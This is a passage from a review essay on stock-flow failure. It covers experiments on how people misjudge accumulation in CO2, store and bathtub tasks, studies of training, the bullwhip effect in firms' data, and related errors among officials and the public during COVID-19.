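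Researchers usually decide by eye whether a drawing copies the stock's curve. Kary and colleagues instead used a statistical model to sort the drawings into rising, falling, flat and abruptly changing lines, and to estimate how certain each classification was. In the CO2 version, the share of rising lines exceeded the share of falling lines by 40 to 69 percentage points (95% interval). In the debt version, the interval ran from 37 points more falling lines to 12 points more rising lines, so there was no clear difference. The debt analogy also reduced the excess of rising lines, though the size of its effect was less certain.

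Kary and colleagues point out that the students who drew falling lines may simply have thought that debt is bad and spending should therefore fall, without working out how far. Falling lines counted in the same category whether or not they ended exactly at the outflow. Only one of the six studies assigned students to versions at random, and it did not include the pure debt version. The debt students could therefore have differed from the CO2 students, although all came from the same university.

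The debt result shows that the percentages in CO2 tasks partly depend on the subject matter. If attitudes to debt can push people towards the right answer, attitudes to climate change or expectations about it could push them towards a wrong one. An MIT student who thought emissions were bound to keep rising might have drawn what they expected instead of what the scenario required.

### The "wait and see" argument

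Sterman and Booth Sweeney believe that these errors matter for policy. They argue, roughly, as follows:

1. Waiting for clear evidence of harm is sensible if people can undo the harm soon after they notice it.
2. Climate change doesn't work this way. CO2 accumulates for as long as emissions exceed removals, and much of the effect on temperature, ice and sea level comes later still.
3. Many people believe that CO2 would level off soon after emissions stopped growing.
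4. This belief makes waiting look safe, so the people who hold it are less willing to support early cuts.

They conclude that low support for cutting emissions may come more from misunderstanding how the climate responds than from indifference to the future or doubt about the risks. Sterman gives the example of a kettle, which you can safely leave on the heat until it whistles because hardly any time passes between the boil, the whistle and your response.

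The physics in the second step is solid, but someone could accept the first two steps and still want to delay some cuts, for example because they expect clean energy to become much cheaper.

The evidence for the third step is mixed. The drawings support it, but participants in Sterner and colleagues' experiment did much better when asked directly about the flows. A voter who hears that a policy will "stabilise emissions" gets no such prompt, so the original task may be closer to what people think when they follow the news. The MIT students may have been better educated than most voters, but the 84% is not an estimate for the public.

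The fourth step has two problems. The first is that the mistake is mainly about how much to cut emissions. Someone who thinks CO2 will level off when emissions do should think a freeze on emissions is enough, and if the present level of CO2 worries them, they should want that freeze now. To think waiting is harmless, they must also believe CO2 would drop quickly after a later cut. Some people do seem to believe this. Sterner and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dryden and others in which people thought CO2 leaves the atmosphere within decades of being emitted. Sterner and colleagues write that each tonne raises the concentration for thousands of years.

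A wrong answer to the task also doesn't imply complacency. Some participants thought that emissions must fall below removals for CO2 to stabilise. They had misunderstood the stock, but they would demand larger cuts than the scenario needs.

Most importantly, the MIT experiments did not test the fourth step. Students made errors that could make waiting look reasonable, and surveys found that many Americans wanted to wait, but the students and the survey respondents were different people. Sterman still saw communication as the main obstacle in his 2011 paper, *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*. The paper calls it "a major bottleneck" that keeps science from playing its proper role in climate policy, and blames confusion among policymakers as well as the public.

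### Do people who understand the task support stronger policy?

To test the fourth step, researchers need to give the same people both the task and a question about policy, as Sterner and colleagues did. Before the course began, participants chose between doing nothing to reduce emissions, reducing them only as climate impacts occur ("wait and see"), taking moderate action now and taking strong action now. Of the 167 people who answered this question and the tasks, 93% chose strong action now.

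With so little disagreement, Sterner and colleagues could not check whether people with better scores wanted stronger policies. But only about a fifth of the full sample solved the main task at the first attempt, so most supporters of strong action must have failed it. People can evidently back strong policy without this kind of understanding, perhaps because they trust climate scientists or care about the environment.

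The sample limits what else the result can show. The participants had signed up for a course on sustainability, and most had a university degree. The argument is about people who are undecided or want to wait, but the study included hardly any of them, so understanding might still make a difference to them.

Evidence on general climate knowledge gives the argument some support. Sterner and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis in which people who knew more about climate science were more likely to accept that climate change is happening. Those who accepted it were more likely to support climate policy, though this second effect was fairly small. However, such studies usually measure knowledge of facts, such as the causes of warming, and a person can know many of these facts and still think that CO2 stays level if emissions do. Sterner and colleagues write that earlier research on climate stock-flow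 failure had not explicitly tested whether task scores correlate with policy support.

A good test would also record political outlook, because it could affect both how people read a climate graph and which policies they favour. If people on one side of politics have read more about carbon budgets and also want stronger laws, scores and support would rise together even if understanding didn't change anyone's mind. Politics could also hide a real effect if people who understand the graph vote with their party anyway. The experiments described here don't settle whether understanding accumulation still predicts support among people with similar politics.

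### Managing an economy that warms the climate

*Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017) had people run a simulated economy instead of asking for their opinions on policy. In each of 250 rounds, the player set a growth target between −5% and +5%, aiming to at least double the economy by the end. Growth produced emissions, emissions accumulated as CO2, and CO2 slowly raised the temperature, which made further growth harder. High targets worked well at first, but by the time the damage appeared, even drastic changes could come too late.

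The researchers told half of the players how these things were connected and that the effects of CO2 would come late and be hard to reverse. The other half had to discover this by playing. In the first experiment, with 100 psychology students in Melbourne, the informed players set lower targets and their economies grew steadily, while the uninformed players' economies boomed and then shrank. A second experiment, with 112 people recruited online in the United States, found the same pattern. In both experiments, informed players did better at reaching the goal. The informed players' targets came close to the best strategy Sewell and colleagues could calculate, which was to aim for about 2.25% growth for most of the game.

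Some players managed a population of bacteria governed by the same equations, and the information helped them too. Prior views on climate change therefore cannot explain the effect. This is an advantage over the graph tasks, where such views could have influenced the answers.

It is less clear what the informed players had learned. Their instructions also told them that it was "advisable to keep CO2 concentration from escalating too high", so some may just have followed the advice. Sewell and colleagues acknowledge that the information may only have made players cautious, and suggest an experiment in which players are told to start with low targets but not why. The information was also mainly about delay and damage, and nobody checked whether players could work out from the flows how CO2 would change.

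The game supports the idea that people act earlier when they know harm will come late and be hard to undo. But the players had a strong reason to act on this knowledge, because within a session of 30 to 40 minutes the warming hurt the same economy they were trying to grow. With real emissions, much of the benefit of cuts goes to other countries and later generations rather than to the people who pay for them today, so someone could fully understand the stock and its delays and still decide that the cost was too high.

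## Experiments that change the format, the subjects or the training

Sterner and colleagues found that many people could say how emissions must relate to removals, but then picked a graph that broke that rule. If people's success depends on how a question is asked, the low scores on the bathtub and store tasks might come partly from the tasks themselves. Researchers have tested this by changing how a task presents its information, who takes it, or what participants learn beforehand.

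### Numbers, drawings and words

Cronin and colleagues thought they had ruled out the format as the main cause of the errors, because students did about as badly with a table or a written list as with a line graph. Fischer and Degen disagree in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*. They point out that the questions meant to show that students could read the graph, such as when the most people entered, only require finding the highest number on the page. Other tasks made students draw graphs, and a person can read a graph without knowing how to draw one. Every version, even the written one, was also full of numbers, which may have led students to calculate instead of asking whether more people were coming in than going out.

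Fischer and Degen tested 277 students and members of the public aged 18 to 75. In one part, 140 people saw the path of a stock, such as the number of customers in a store over ten minutes, and drew flows that would produce it, as in the CO2 task. Some were told how many customers were inside at the start, and some saw the earlier outflow as a full line while others saw only a dot. Neither detail affects the answer, since a drawing counted as correct if its flows were consistent with the stock's path.

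| Starting number given | Earlier outflow shown as | Correct drawings |
|---|---|---|
| No | Dot | 16% |
| Yes | Dot | 29% |
| No | Line | 30% |
| Yes | Line | 40% |

If people simply lacked the concept of accumulation, irrelevant details should not have helped them. But each version also had its own story and numbers (members of a club, customers in a store, guests at a party and nuts collected by a squirrel), so the stories may account for part of the differences. Most people failed even the easiest version.

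The starting number made a bigger difference in the written version of the twelve-minute store task. Of the people told that 32 customers were inside at the start, 80% answered correctly, compared with 40% of the others. Only 30 people took this version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The store is fullest at minutes 6 and 7 whatever the starting number. In Fischer and Degen's version, where 8 people leave in minute 6 instead of 7, a store that starts with 32 people holds 43 at its fullest and 19 at the end. But people who think the starting number matters will get stuck without it, which may explain many of the "can't be determined" answers in the original task. Fischer and Degen think the number let people calculate but didn't help them see how the flows relate. Still, the result suggests that many of those who fail can add and subtract well enough to find the answer once they have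 a starting number.

In their drawing experiment, 107 people answered the same question in words and then on a graph. Almost everyone could read which of two flows was larger, and 89% picked the right statement of how the flows must relate for a stock to fall or stay level. Only 57% then drew this correctly. The share was 79% when the stock had to fall but only 35% when it had to stay level, in which case 22% drew two parallel lines with a gap between them.

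Fischer and Degen think these people knew that the flows had to be equal and believed that parallel lines showed this. If so, some wrong answers in the CO2 tasks, where many people draw emissions that stay above removals, come from trouble with drawing. But the question in words offered only three answers (the inflow is larger, smaller or equal), and a person could choose "equal" while thinking of two flows that merely change in step. Some of Sterner and colleagues' participants thought that a constant gap between emissions and removals would keep CO2 constant, and parallel lines accurately show that mistaken belief.

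Each of the 107 also answered one multiple-choice question with no graph. In the bathtub version, water runs in from the tap and leaks out through a drain that doesn't seal. After ten minutes you want to keep the water at its current level. The right answer is to close the tap a little, and 98% chose it. In a similar problem about a piggy bank, 90% answered correctly. In the CO2 version, which included percentages and some technical terms, 70% understood that CO2 would keep rising after a given cut in emissions.

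Fischer and Degen conclude that people understand stocks and flows as long as they don't have to work out the relationship from figures. The 98% is weak support for this, because most people have turned off a tap when the bath was full enough and could answer from habit. The questions also require only one comparison between two flows, whereas in the store task the comparison changes from minute to minute and the student has to notice when it reverses. The CO2 result is more persuasive because few people have a relevant habit. But budgets, warehouse records and emissions reports consist of figures, so people who need the relationship described in words often won't have that description.

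Fischer and Degen expected people to copy the stock's shape less often if the graph discouraged it, so they gave some participants an inflow that was already falling while the stock rose. But about 16% of these participants drew correct flows, compared with 17% of those whose inflow rose with the stock.

### Eighteen versions of one graph

In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) kept the line graph and the wording of the store task and changed only the shape of the curves. In all 18 versions, the store fills and then empties. The curves cross at minute 10, 15 or 20, and the area between them is two, three or four times as large on one side of the crossing as on the other.

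The 957 participants took part online for $0.50 each. They first judged which area was larger in each of the 18 graphs, and about 98% of these judgements were correct. Each person then answered the usual four questions about one of the graphs. Only 18% found when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. No feature of the graph reliably affected these scores, and people who judged the areas more accurately did no better on the stock questions. The researchers calculated that the data were 19 to 29 times more likely if accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated than if it was related. This result is only limited evidence, because 59% of the participants had judged every graph correctly, leaving few poor judges for comparison.

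The experiment shows that an inability to see which area is larger doesn't explain why people fail, as the small test on MIT support staff had already suggested. It is consistent with the Heidelberg results, since Gonzalez and colleagues never replaced the graph with words or told anyone the starting number.

### Looking at the peaks or the whole graph

People may be able to see the areas but not attend to them when they answer. *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions* (Fischer and Gonzalez, 2013) distinguishes *local* processing, which concentrates on details, from *global* processing, which takes in the overall pattern. In the store task, someone processing locally would focus on the minute with the tallest peak or the widest gap. Someone processing globally would see that more people enter than leave during the first part of the half hour, and more leave than enter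 afterwards.

In one experiment, 148 adults in the United States received the same store graph with two sets of questions. The local set asked the usual questions about particular minutes, including when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. The global set divided the half hour at minute 14 and asked, for each part, whether more people were entering or leaving and whether the number inside was increasing, decreasing or stable. Only 20% found the fullest minute and 16% the emptiest, but 57% correctly described how the number of people changed in the first part and 77% in the second. More confident people also tended to be more accurate on the global questions ($r = 0.37$), but not on the local ones.

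The gap overstates how much the wording helps people think. The global questions include the minute at which the curves cross, which is the answer to the hardest part of the original task. The question about which flow is larger also comes just before the one about what happens to the stock, and guessing among three options gives the right answer a third of the time. Even with this help, 43% got the direction of the stock wrong in a period when more people were entering than leaving.

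Two other tests didn't depend on the wording. Fischer and Gonzalez measured each person's usual style by showing them a large shape made of small ones, such as a square built from little squares, and asking which of two other figures looked more similar. People who matched the overall shape did slightly better on the store questions ($r = 0.21$), unless they had just done an exercise that put everyone in a global frame of mind. That exercise was to describe the outlines of whole American states on a map, while other participants described only where the capital was or named something typical of the state. Among those who got the original questions first, 24% of the people who had described whole outlines found the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 12% of the rest. The difference was borderline and rests on few people, since only 51 did the exercise and about half of them answered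 the original questions first. Gonzalez and colleagues report that people also made fewer errors after the global exercise in a later version of the experiment, published in 2016.

The attention account explains why so many people choose a peak, but it can't be the whole explanation. The 957 online participants had just compared 18 pairs of areas, which should have made them consider the whole graph, yet their scores were no better than those on Fischer and Gonzalez's local questions. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have made participants less likely to choose a peak than people in earlier studies, but about a third of those who got a stock question wrong said the answer couldn't be determined. Someone can look at the right part of the graph without knowing that the area between the curves is the number of people the store has gained or lost.

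### Does knowing the subject help?

Doctors have to keep track of stocks such as the fluid in a patient's body, so medical training might protect against these errors. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, compared 180 medical students with 180 students from a non-medical school in the same city. Everyone saw the same curves as in the store task, presented with one of six stories, four medical and two non-medical. About 30 people from each group got each story. The table shows the share who found when the stock was highest and lowest.

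| Story | Medical students, highest | Others, highest | Medical students, lowest | Others, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% | 41% | 23% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% | 59% | 27% |
| All stories | 29% | 13% | 23% | 14% |

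The medical students did best on the store story, where medical knowledge doesn't help, and those with more medical training did no better than those with less. This suggests that their advantage came from general ability or from how the researchers tested them. The medical students volunteered by email and answered online, and the researchers dropped anyone who took more than 20 minutes. The other students filled in a paper form in a student centre for a candy bar.

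Some of the medical stories may have been unfair. The curves in the glucose story show the production of glucagon and insulin, hormones that raise and lower blood sugar, rather than sugar entering and leaving the blood. A student who knows this could reasonably doubt that blood sugar peaks exactly when the curves cross. The temperature story has a similar problem, because its curves show attempts to warm up and cool down rather than heat gained and lost. The fluids story does describe a true stock, with a drip as the inflow and urine as the outflow, and there the medical students did much better than the others. But two-thirds of them still got the maximum wrong. They averaged only 1.5 years of medical education, so the results don't show how experienced doctors would do.

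Technical education has a similarly mixed record. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) reports giving the store task to 90 students at an Indian Institute of Technology, all with scientific or technical backgrounds. Only 19% found the minute when the store was fullest, about the same as the online participants in the United States. In Sterman's *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, 51% of 255 MIT students, most of them graduate students, found it. Sterman found that their field of study made no difference, but he notes that nearly all of them had strong quantitative training, so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect. Choudhary and colleagues also cite studies in which Chinese students who were well trained in mathematics made fewer errors than Western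 students. The groups differ in so many ways that none of these comparisons can show how much schooling matters.

### Listening to people solve the problem

Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021), in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, asked 40 students in Istanbul who were training to teach mathematics to think aloud while doing the store task and then the square-wave bathtub task. *Metacognition* means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, for example by planning and checking answers. If an answer was wrong, the researchers said so without explaining why and let the student try again.

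| | Store task | Bathtub task |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 6 | 20 |
| Solved at the second attempt | 8 | 7 |
| Not solved | 26 | 13 |

In the store task, eight students planned to use only one flow, for example by looking for the minute when the most people entered. Another 21 started with the difference between the two flows at a single moment. Eleven thought of adding up the differences over time or comparing the areas, and nine of them solved the task. Only three students showed that they had noticed the words "over a 30-minute period", and all three were among the six who succeeded on the first attempt. In the bathtub task, eight students ignored the outflow, and none of them solved the task even after learning they were wrong.

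In the store task, 90% of the students made no attempt to check an answer, although comparing it with a neighbouring minute or two could have shown that it was wrong. Those who failed twice mostly rechecked their arithmetic or their drawing instead of rereading the question, and some insisted that they had been right.

Aşık and Doğança Küçük suggest that poor planning and checking may cause the error, but they could also be symptoms of it. A student who has never thought of the store as something that fills and empties has no better plan to make and nothing to check the answer against. The researchers also rated the recordings together and could see in the videos who had succeeded, which may have influenced their ratings. An experiment that changes how people think, for example by prompting them to be more careful, gives better evidence about the cause.

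In *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan tested, with 400 participants, the idea that people answer stock questions by quick intuition and would do better with deliberate reasoning. Participants who answered an analytical question just before the store task were significantly more likely to get the stock questions right. This suggests that some people have the necessary ability but don't use it unless prompted. It also fits the 2009 experiments, in which the chance to leave early did not improve first attempts, since even people who badly want the right answer may trust the first one that comes to mind.

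### Does understanding accumulation help people manage a stock?

Researchers often assume that people manage stocks badly because they don't understand accumulation. Strohhecker, in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, tested this by giving 79 business students in Frankfurt a management game and then a set of paper tasks. In the game, the students ran a factory that made pump parts. Each week for 26 simulated weeks, they decided how many parts to start making, and each batch took three weeks. Customers began by ordering 1,000 parts a week, and ordered less if deliveries were late. The students earned more money the lower their costs were.

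Many players did worse than they would have by following a simple rule. Just copying each week's incoming orders would have cost about €147,000, and 33 of the 72 players with usable results did worse than that. Making 1,000 parts every week until week 22 and then stopping would have cost about €180,000, and 27 players did worse.

The students then took five tests of accumulation, including a version of the store task set in a bank branch, the bathtub task and questions on government deficits and debt. Their average score was 49%. Students with higher scores tended to have lower costs in the game, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in cost.

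Strohhecker also had the results of an intelligence test that 63 of the players had taken when they applied to the school, along with their grades in economics and business courses. Once he allowed for both, the link between understanding accumulation and costs shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Intelligence still predicted lower costs. Clever students may do well on both kinds of task, and understanding accumulation may add little of its own. But with so few players, the estimate was very imprecise, and the data are compatible with no link at all and with one as strong as it had seemed before the adjustment.

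The weak link makes sense because the game also tests how players handle a delay, a supply line and customers who react to late deliveries. A course that raises scores on bathtub problems might do little for a manager who forgets what is on order.

### Teaching people about stocks and flows

Sterman reviewed the few earlier studies of training and found problems with most of them. In one by Kainz and Ossimitz, students took a 90-minute crash course, and their average score on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36% to 54%. But the test after the course used almost the same problems as the one before, and only 64 of the 94 students took it. The students who missed it may have been the weaker ones, which would have raised the average even if nobody had learned anything.

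Sterman ran his own study in a half-term introductory course that he taught at MIT in 2008. Two of its 80-minute classes dealt only with stocks and flows, and students also read textbook chapters and did one assignment on them. On the first day, 51% of the students found when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest. In the ninth class, 167 of them did the drawing task with eight pairs of flows. Cronin and colleagues had given the same task to 282 students on the first day of the same course a year earlier, and Sterman compared the two sets of drawings.

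| Flows | Wrong on the first day (2007) | Wrong in the ninth class (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap between inflow and outflow | 21% | 15% |
| Inflow changes in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Inflow curves or changes direction | 64% | 41% |
| All | 46% | 25% |

The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow fell from 33% to 13%. The two classes were very similar in age, education and work experience, and the students who missed the second test had done about as well on the first day as those who took it. The improvement is therefore probably real, although a comparison between two years can't rule out other causes. A quarter of these highly selected students still got the task wrong after the course, and half of those were still copying. Sterman thinks the students needed more practice, and doubts that short workshops can do much.

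The Indian study has a stronger design because Choudhary and colleagues used a computer to pick 45 students at random from 90 applicants for a course on modelling social systems. Those 45 had 42 hours of teaching over five months, including work with simulation software. The other 45 did not take the course. All 90 did the original store task at the start, four of the eight drawing problems in the middle of the course, and the other four at the end.

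| Test | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Start: when the store was fullest | 18% | 20% |
| Start: when the store was emptiest | 18% | 16% |
| Middle: four drawing problems | 48% | 31% |
| End: four drawing problems | 79% | 23% |

The two groups did equally well at the start, and by the end the taught students did more than three times as well as the others, though the last four problems included the hardest ones. Across both sets of drawings, 59% of the taught students' wrong answers copied the shape of a flow, compared with 86% of the others'. The groups had equal practice with the tests, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

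The students who weren't taught may have had little reason to try, since the course had turned them down. The taught students may also have practised very similar problems in class. Only 22% of them drew the right curve on the fourth problem, in the middle of the course, but 98% did on the fifth, at the end, although the flows in both problems were constant or changed at a steady rate. Such a large jump shows that the teaching worked for this type of problem, but the students could as easily have learned a method for drawing such curves as gained a better grasp of accumulation.

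Other methods don't need a whole course. Choudhary and colleagues describe an experiment in which Indian students who had used the Dynamic Climate Change Simulator, a computer program that shows how emissions affect CO2 over time, did better on the CO2 stabilization task than students who hadn't. Choudhary and colleagues warn that such a program may teach people about the climate without helping them with other stocks. Aşık and Doğança Küçük cite a 2012 study by Gonzalez and Wong, in which people compared two problems before doing the store task. Comparing problems whose stocks behaved the same way reduced errors more than comparing problems whose graphs looked alike. This is encouraging, since people who notice what a bathtub and a bank account have in common are more likely to recognise the next example.

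### Does the learning carry over and last?

Most of these tests used the problem people had practised or a close relative of it. The best evidence on whether the skill carries over to harder problems comes from three experiments by Pala and Vennix (2005), which Sterman summarises. Students in an introductory system dynamics course improved more on the store task than students in a research methods course. But another group did worse on the factory task, which involves a production delay, after a semester of system dynamics than before it. In the third experiment, the teaching produced no significant improvement on the climate task. The factory result is hard to explain, because the students took the same test twice and should have improved from practice alone.

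Jensen (2008) tested whether relevant training helps people control a system, using a computer game in which players tried to bring populations of rabbits and foxes into balance. Fifteen system dynamics students in Norway did about as well as 22 engineering students and 10 first-year students in Sweden. The groups are too small, and differ in too many ways, to be strong evidence that training doesn't help. Playing a game doesn't seem to teach accumulation either. Most of Sterman's MIT students had played the beer game, usually about a year before his course, but they did no better on the store task or the drawings than the students who hadn't.

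Neither Sterman nor Choudhary and colleagues tested their students again after the course ended. Both gave their final tests during a course on such systems, when students had good reason to expect a question about accumulation. Sterman says that researchers would have to follow students for years and test them in everyday situations, without hinting that the problem involves a stock. The training studies described here measured answers to set problems or performance in a game, not the decisions people later made at work or with their own money.

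## Do managers, officials and the public make these errors outside the laboratory?

Outside the laboratory, researchers often see the result of a decision but not the reasoning behind it. A company's accounts, for example, record its sales and how much stock it held, but not what its managers believed when they placed their orders. For firms, the result researchers have measured most is the bullwhip effect.

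### The bullwhip effect in company data

Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, looked for the bullwhip effect in data on whole industries in the United States. They counted an industry as showing the effect if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries showed it, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not. Demand was also not much more volatile for manufacturers than for retailers, although it would have been if every stage of the supply chain had added to the swings.

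Seasons explain much of this. A firm that makes garden furniture can run its factory at a steady rate all year and build up stock for the summer, so its production varies less than its sales. When Cachon and colleagues removed seasonal variation, 61 of 75 industries amplified the variation in demand, compared with 39 when they left it in. Firms that smooth production across the seasons are managing a stock well, at least when the changes in demand are predictable.

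Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, used the quarterly accounts of 4,297 public US companies between 1974 and 2008 to calculate each firm's production, adding the change in its inventory to the cost of the goods it sold. Production varied more than sales at 65% of the firms. The variance of production was higher than that of sales by 15.8% on average, with a median of 6.7%. Firms differed widely, and only about a quarter had a difference between half and twice that average.

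The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. When one firm has a surge in orders, another may have a slump, and the two cancel out in an industry total. A seasonal peak does not cancel out because it hits all the firms at once. Bray and Mendelson showed this by grouping the firms in their sample into broader and broader industries. The average effect fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally to slightly below zero.

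Data on single products come closer to the beer game. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* found the effect in 99% of the 162 car models it covered. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a review of the field, describes the effect as almost inevitable for individual products.

| Setting | How much more orders or production varied than sales |
|---|---|
| Sterman's beer game, from one player to the next supplier | 60% to 96% more |
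| Car models, average | 120% more |
| US public companies, average | 16% more |
| US public companies, median | 7% more |
| Retailers among those companies, average | 3% less |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because company accounts combine all of a firm's products over three months, which can hide fast swings in a single product. About two thirds of the companies amplify, as players do in the laboratory, but the typical company amplifies much less than a beer-game player.

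The timing also differs from the game, in which Sterman's players had no warning that customers would start buying more. Bray and Mendelson estimated that 51% of the amplification came from changes in demand that firms learned about less than three months ahead, but 30% came from changes they could foresee more than nine months ahead, which a manager's panic over empty shelves can't explain.

### Sound reasons to amplify

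Even a large bullwhip effect would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week, and its manager keeps five weeks' sales, or 500 units, in stock and on order combined. Sales rise to 110 a week, and she has good reason to think they will stay there. She now needs 550 units, so she orders 110 to replace what she sold and another 50 to reach the new level. Her order has risen by 60% after a 10% rise in sales, even though she correctly counted the units already on order.

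Batching has a similar effect. A shop that steadily sells 10 cases a day but orders 70 once a week to fill a truck saves on transport, but its daily orders are much more uneven than its sales. A shop that stocks up during a supplier's price promotion also buys in bursts. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* recommends changing the incentives, for example by offering fewer discounts and by mixing products in one truck so that smaller orders of each are economical. It also recommends that suppliers ration scarce goods by past sales, so that customers gain nothing by exaggerating their orders.

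Bray and Mendelson worked out how a firm can minimize its combined inventory and production costs. If running out of stock or holding too much is expensive compared with changing the rate of production, it can be best to let production vary more than demand. If changing production is more expensive, it is best to smooth production. The car makers seem to have done some of both. For three-quarters of the car models, production was at least 5% smoother than it would have been if changing output had cost nothing, though for nearly all of them it still varied more than sales.

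Shortages give firms another reason to increase their orders. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) followed 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain for 1,370 days. The stores ordered from one warehouse, which normally filled 95% of their orders but only 36% when its stock of a product was in its lowest tenth. Store staff could see the warehouse's stock on their screens, and they ordered a given product on 12.8% of days when the warehouse was running low, compared with 9.6% in normal times.

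The warehouse filled orders in the sequence they arrived, so a store gained nothing by asking for more than it wanted, but it did gain by ordering early, before the warehouse ran out. Each store was acting sensibly for itself, although the rush left the chain as a whole worse off, as in a bank run. Bray and colleagues attribute about a tenth of the chain's bullwhip effect to these runs.

Even this chain's unusually detailed records can't show whether staff neglected the supply line. About 95% of shipments arrived the next day, so there was almost nothing on order to overlook. Software also suggested every order, and staff changed only about 10% of them. Because the software didn't account for the warehouse's stock, the early orders probably came from those changes.

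Financial data show little sign of costly errors. In Sterman's game, teams' costs were about ten times his benchmark. Singhal and Wu (2024), in *The Bullwhip Effect and Stock Returns*, compared the effect with share performance at about 7,200 public firms between 1985 and 2018 and found no reliable harm. They did find some evidence that firms with a larger bullwhip effect turn over their inventory more slowly. Share prices are a weak test, since investors may already expect the effect, but losses on anything like the scale of the game should be visible somewhere.

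Company data support the claim that swings in orders often grow along a supply chain (the bullwhip effect), but they don't show how much of the growth comes from neglect of the supply line. *Hidden causes behind fluctuating demand in supply chains*, a Stockholm School of Economics summary of a review, lists faulty thinking as one group of causes beside others, such as poor information and badly designed incentives, and describes them as hard to separate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that the bullwhip effect makes a supplier's order backlog a worse guide to its future sales and earnings, which puts the supplier in the position of a factory player in the beer game.

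### Officials and climate negotiators

In his 2011 paper on climate communication, Sterman writes that there is "no reason to believe policymakers are immune" to the errors his students made. He points out that his MIT students resemble future leaders in business and government, except that they have more scientific training than most. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it directly would mean giving ministers, civil servants or negotiators the store task or the CO2 task. Research on officials has mostly measured other abilities.

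*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes an experiment with policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, then saw a summary of climate models' forecasts in one of three formats and estimated again. They gave the forecasts less weight than their earlier beliefs. They revised their estimates more when the summary showed the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range.

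The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 MBA students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a simulated negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the officials' but ended with different estimates, so students are not always good stand-ins for officials. The experiment does not test whether people understand accumulation, because an official can distrust a forecast and still know that CO2 rises whenever emissions exceed removals.

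In another study, reported by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, 191 delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly guessed how much of the public supports climate action. Their average guess was 37%, while earlier research had put the figure at 69%. This is a large error about a quantity that matters to their work, but a delegate could correct it by reading a poll, and the question did not require anyone to infer a stock from its flows.

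The evidence on feedback loops is slightly more direct. Sterman cites Robert Axelrod's *Structure of Decision* (1976), which studied how political elites reason about cause and effect and found that few of them considered any loops. Leaders may know of loops that they don't mention, so this is weaker evidence than a wrong answer to a problem. When officials get climate questions wrong, the cause may be the text they were given. Sterman applied a readability formula to the IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers, and it estimated that readers would need nearly 17 years of education to understand the text.

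Moxnes's fisheries experiment, in which people from the sector bought too many boats, is therefore still the closest thing to a test of how officials manage a stock.

### The public in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, the public had to follow a count of COVID-19 cases that was growing exponentially and lagged behind infections. The total number of recorded cases is a stock, and new recorded cases are its inflow. Infected people enter the count only after they fall ill, get tested and receive a result. Suppose infections double every three days and take nine days to show up. When the count stands at 1,000, about 8,000 people have already been infected. If measures stopped all transmission that day, the count would still climb to 8,000 over the next nine days, and someone watching only the count would think the measures had failed. The 7,000 people not yet counted are like the beer that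 a player in the beer game has ordered but not received.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* found that people misjudged the growth of coronavirus cases. This is one of the best matches between laboratory and real-world errors, because participants were recalling an event that was in the news and affected their own lives, rather than extrapolating an invented series. The experiment also found that correcting the error made people more willing to support distancing. The research on CO2 lacks a comparable link between understanding a quantity and supporting a policy on it.

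The match applies only to exponential growth bias. Participants estimated totals and did not have to work them out from daily flows, so their errors are weak evidence about stock-flow failure. They also placed no orders, so the task could not test whether they would forget the supply line.

Hoarding is harder to interpret. According to Supply Chain Digest (2021), which cites a Wall Street Journal column, retail demand for toilet paper rose by more than 700% early in the pandemic, while people used about as much as before. Purchases are the flow into a household's stock, and use is the flow out. A household that buys eight weeks' supply in one week can then buy none for the next seven. A manufacturer who mistook purchases for use might build a production line just before sales collapsed.

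However, sales figures can't show that shoppers misunderstood anything. Someone who expects bare shelves next week has the same reason to buy early as the staff of the Chinese supermarkets. To find an error, researchers would have to know how much stock shoppers believed was on its way. The same problem affects the wider measurements. Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries*, found that the pandemic intensified the effect, though unevenly across industries. Some of the increase may have come from panic or neglect, and some from sensible orders by firms whose suppliers had closed.

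### Do the laboratory results carry over?

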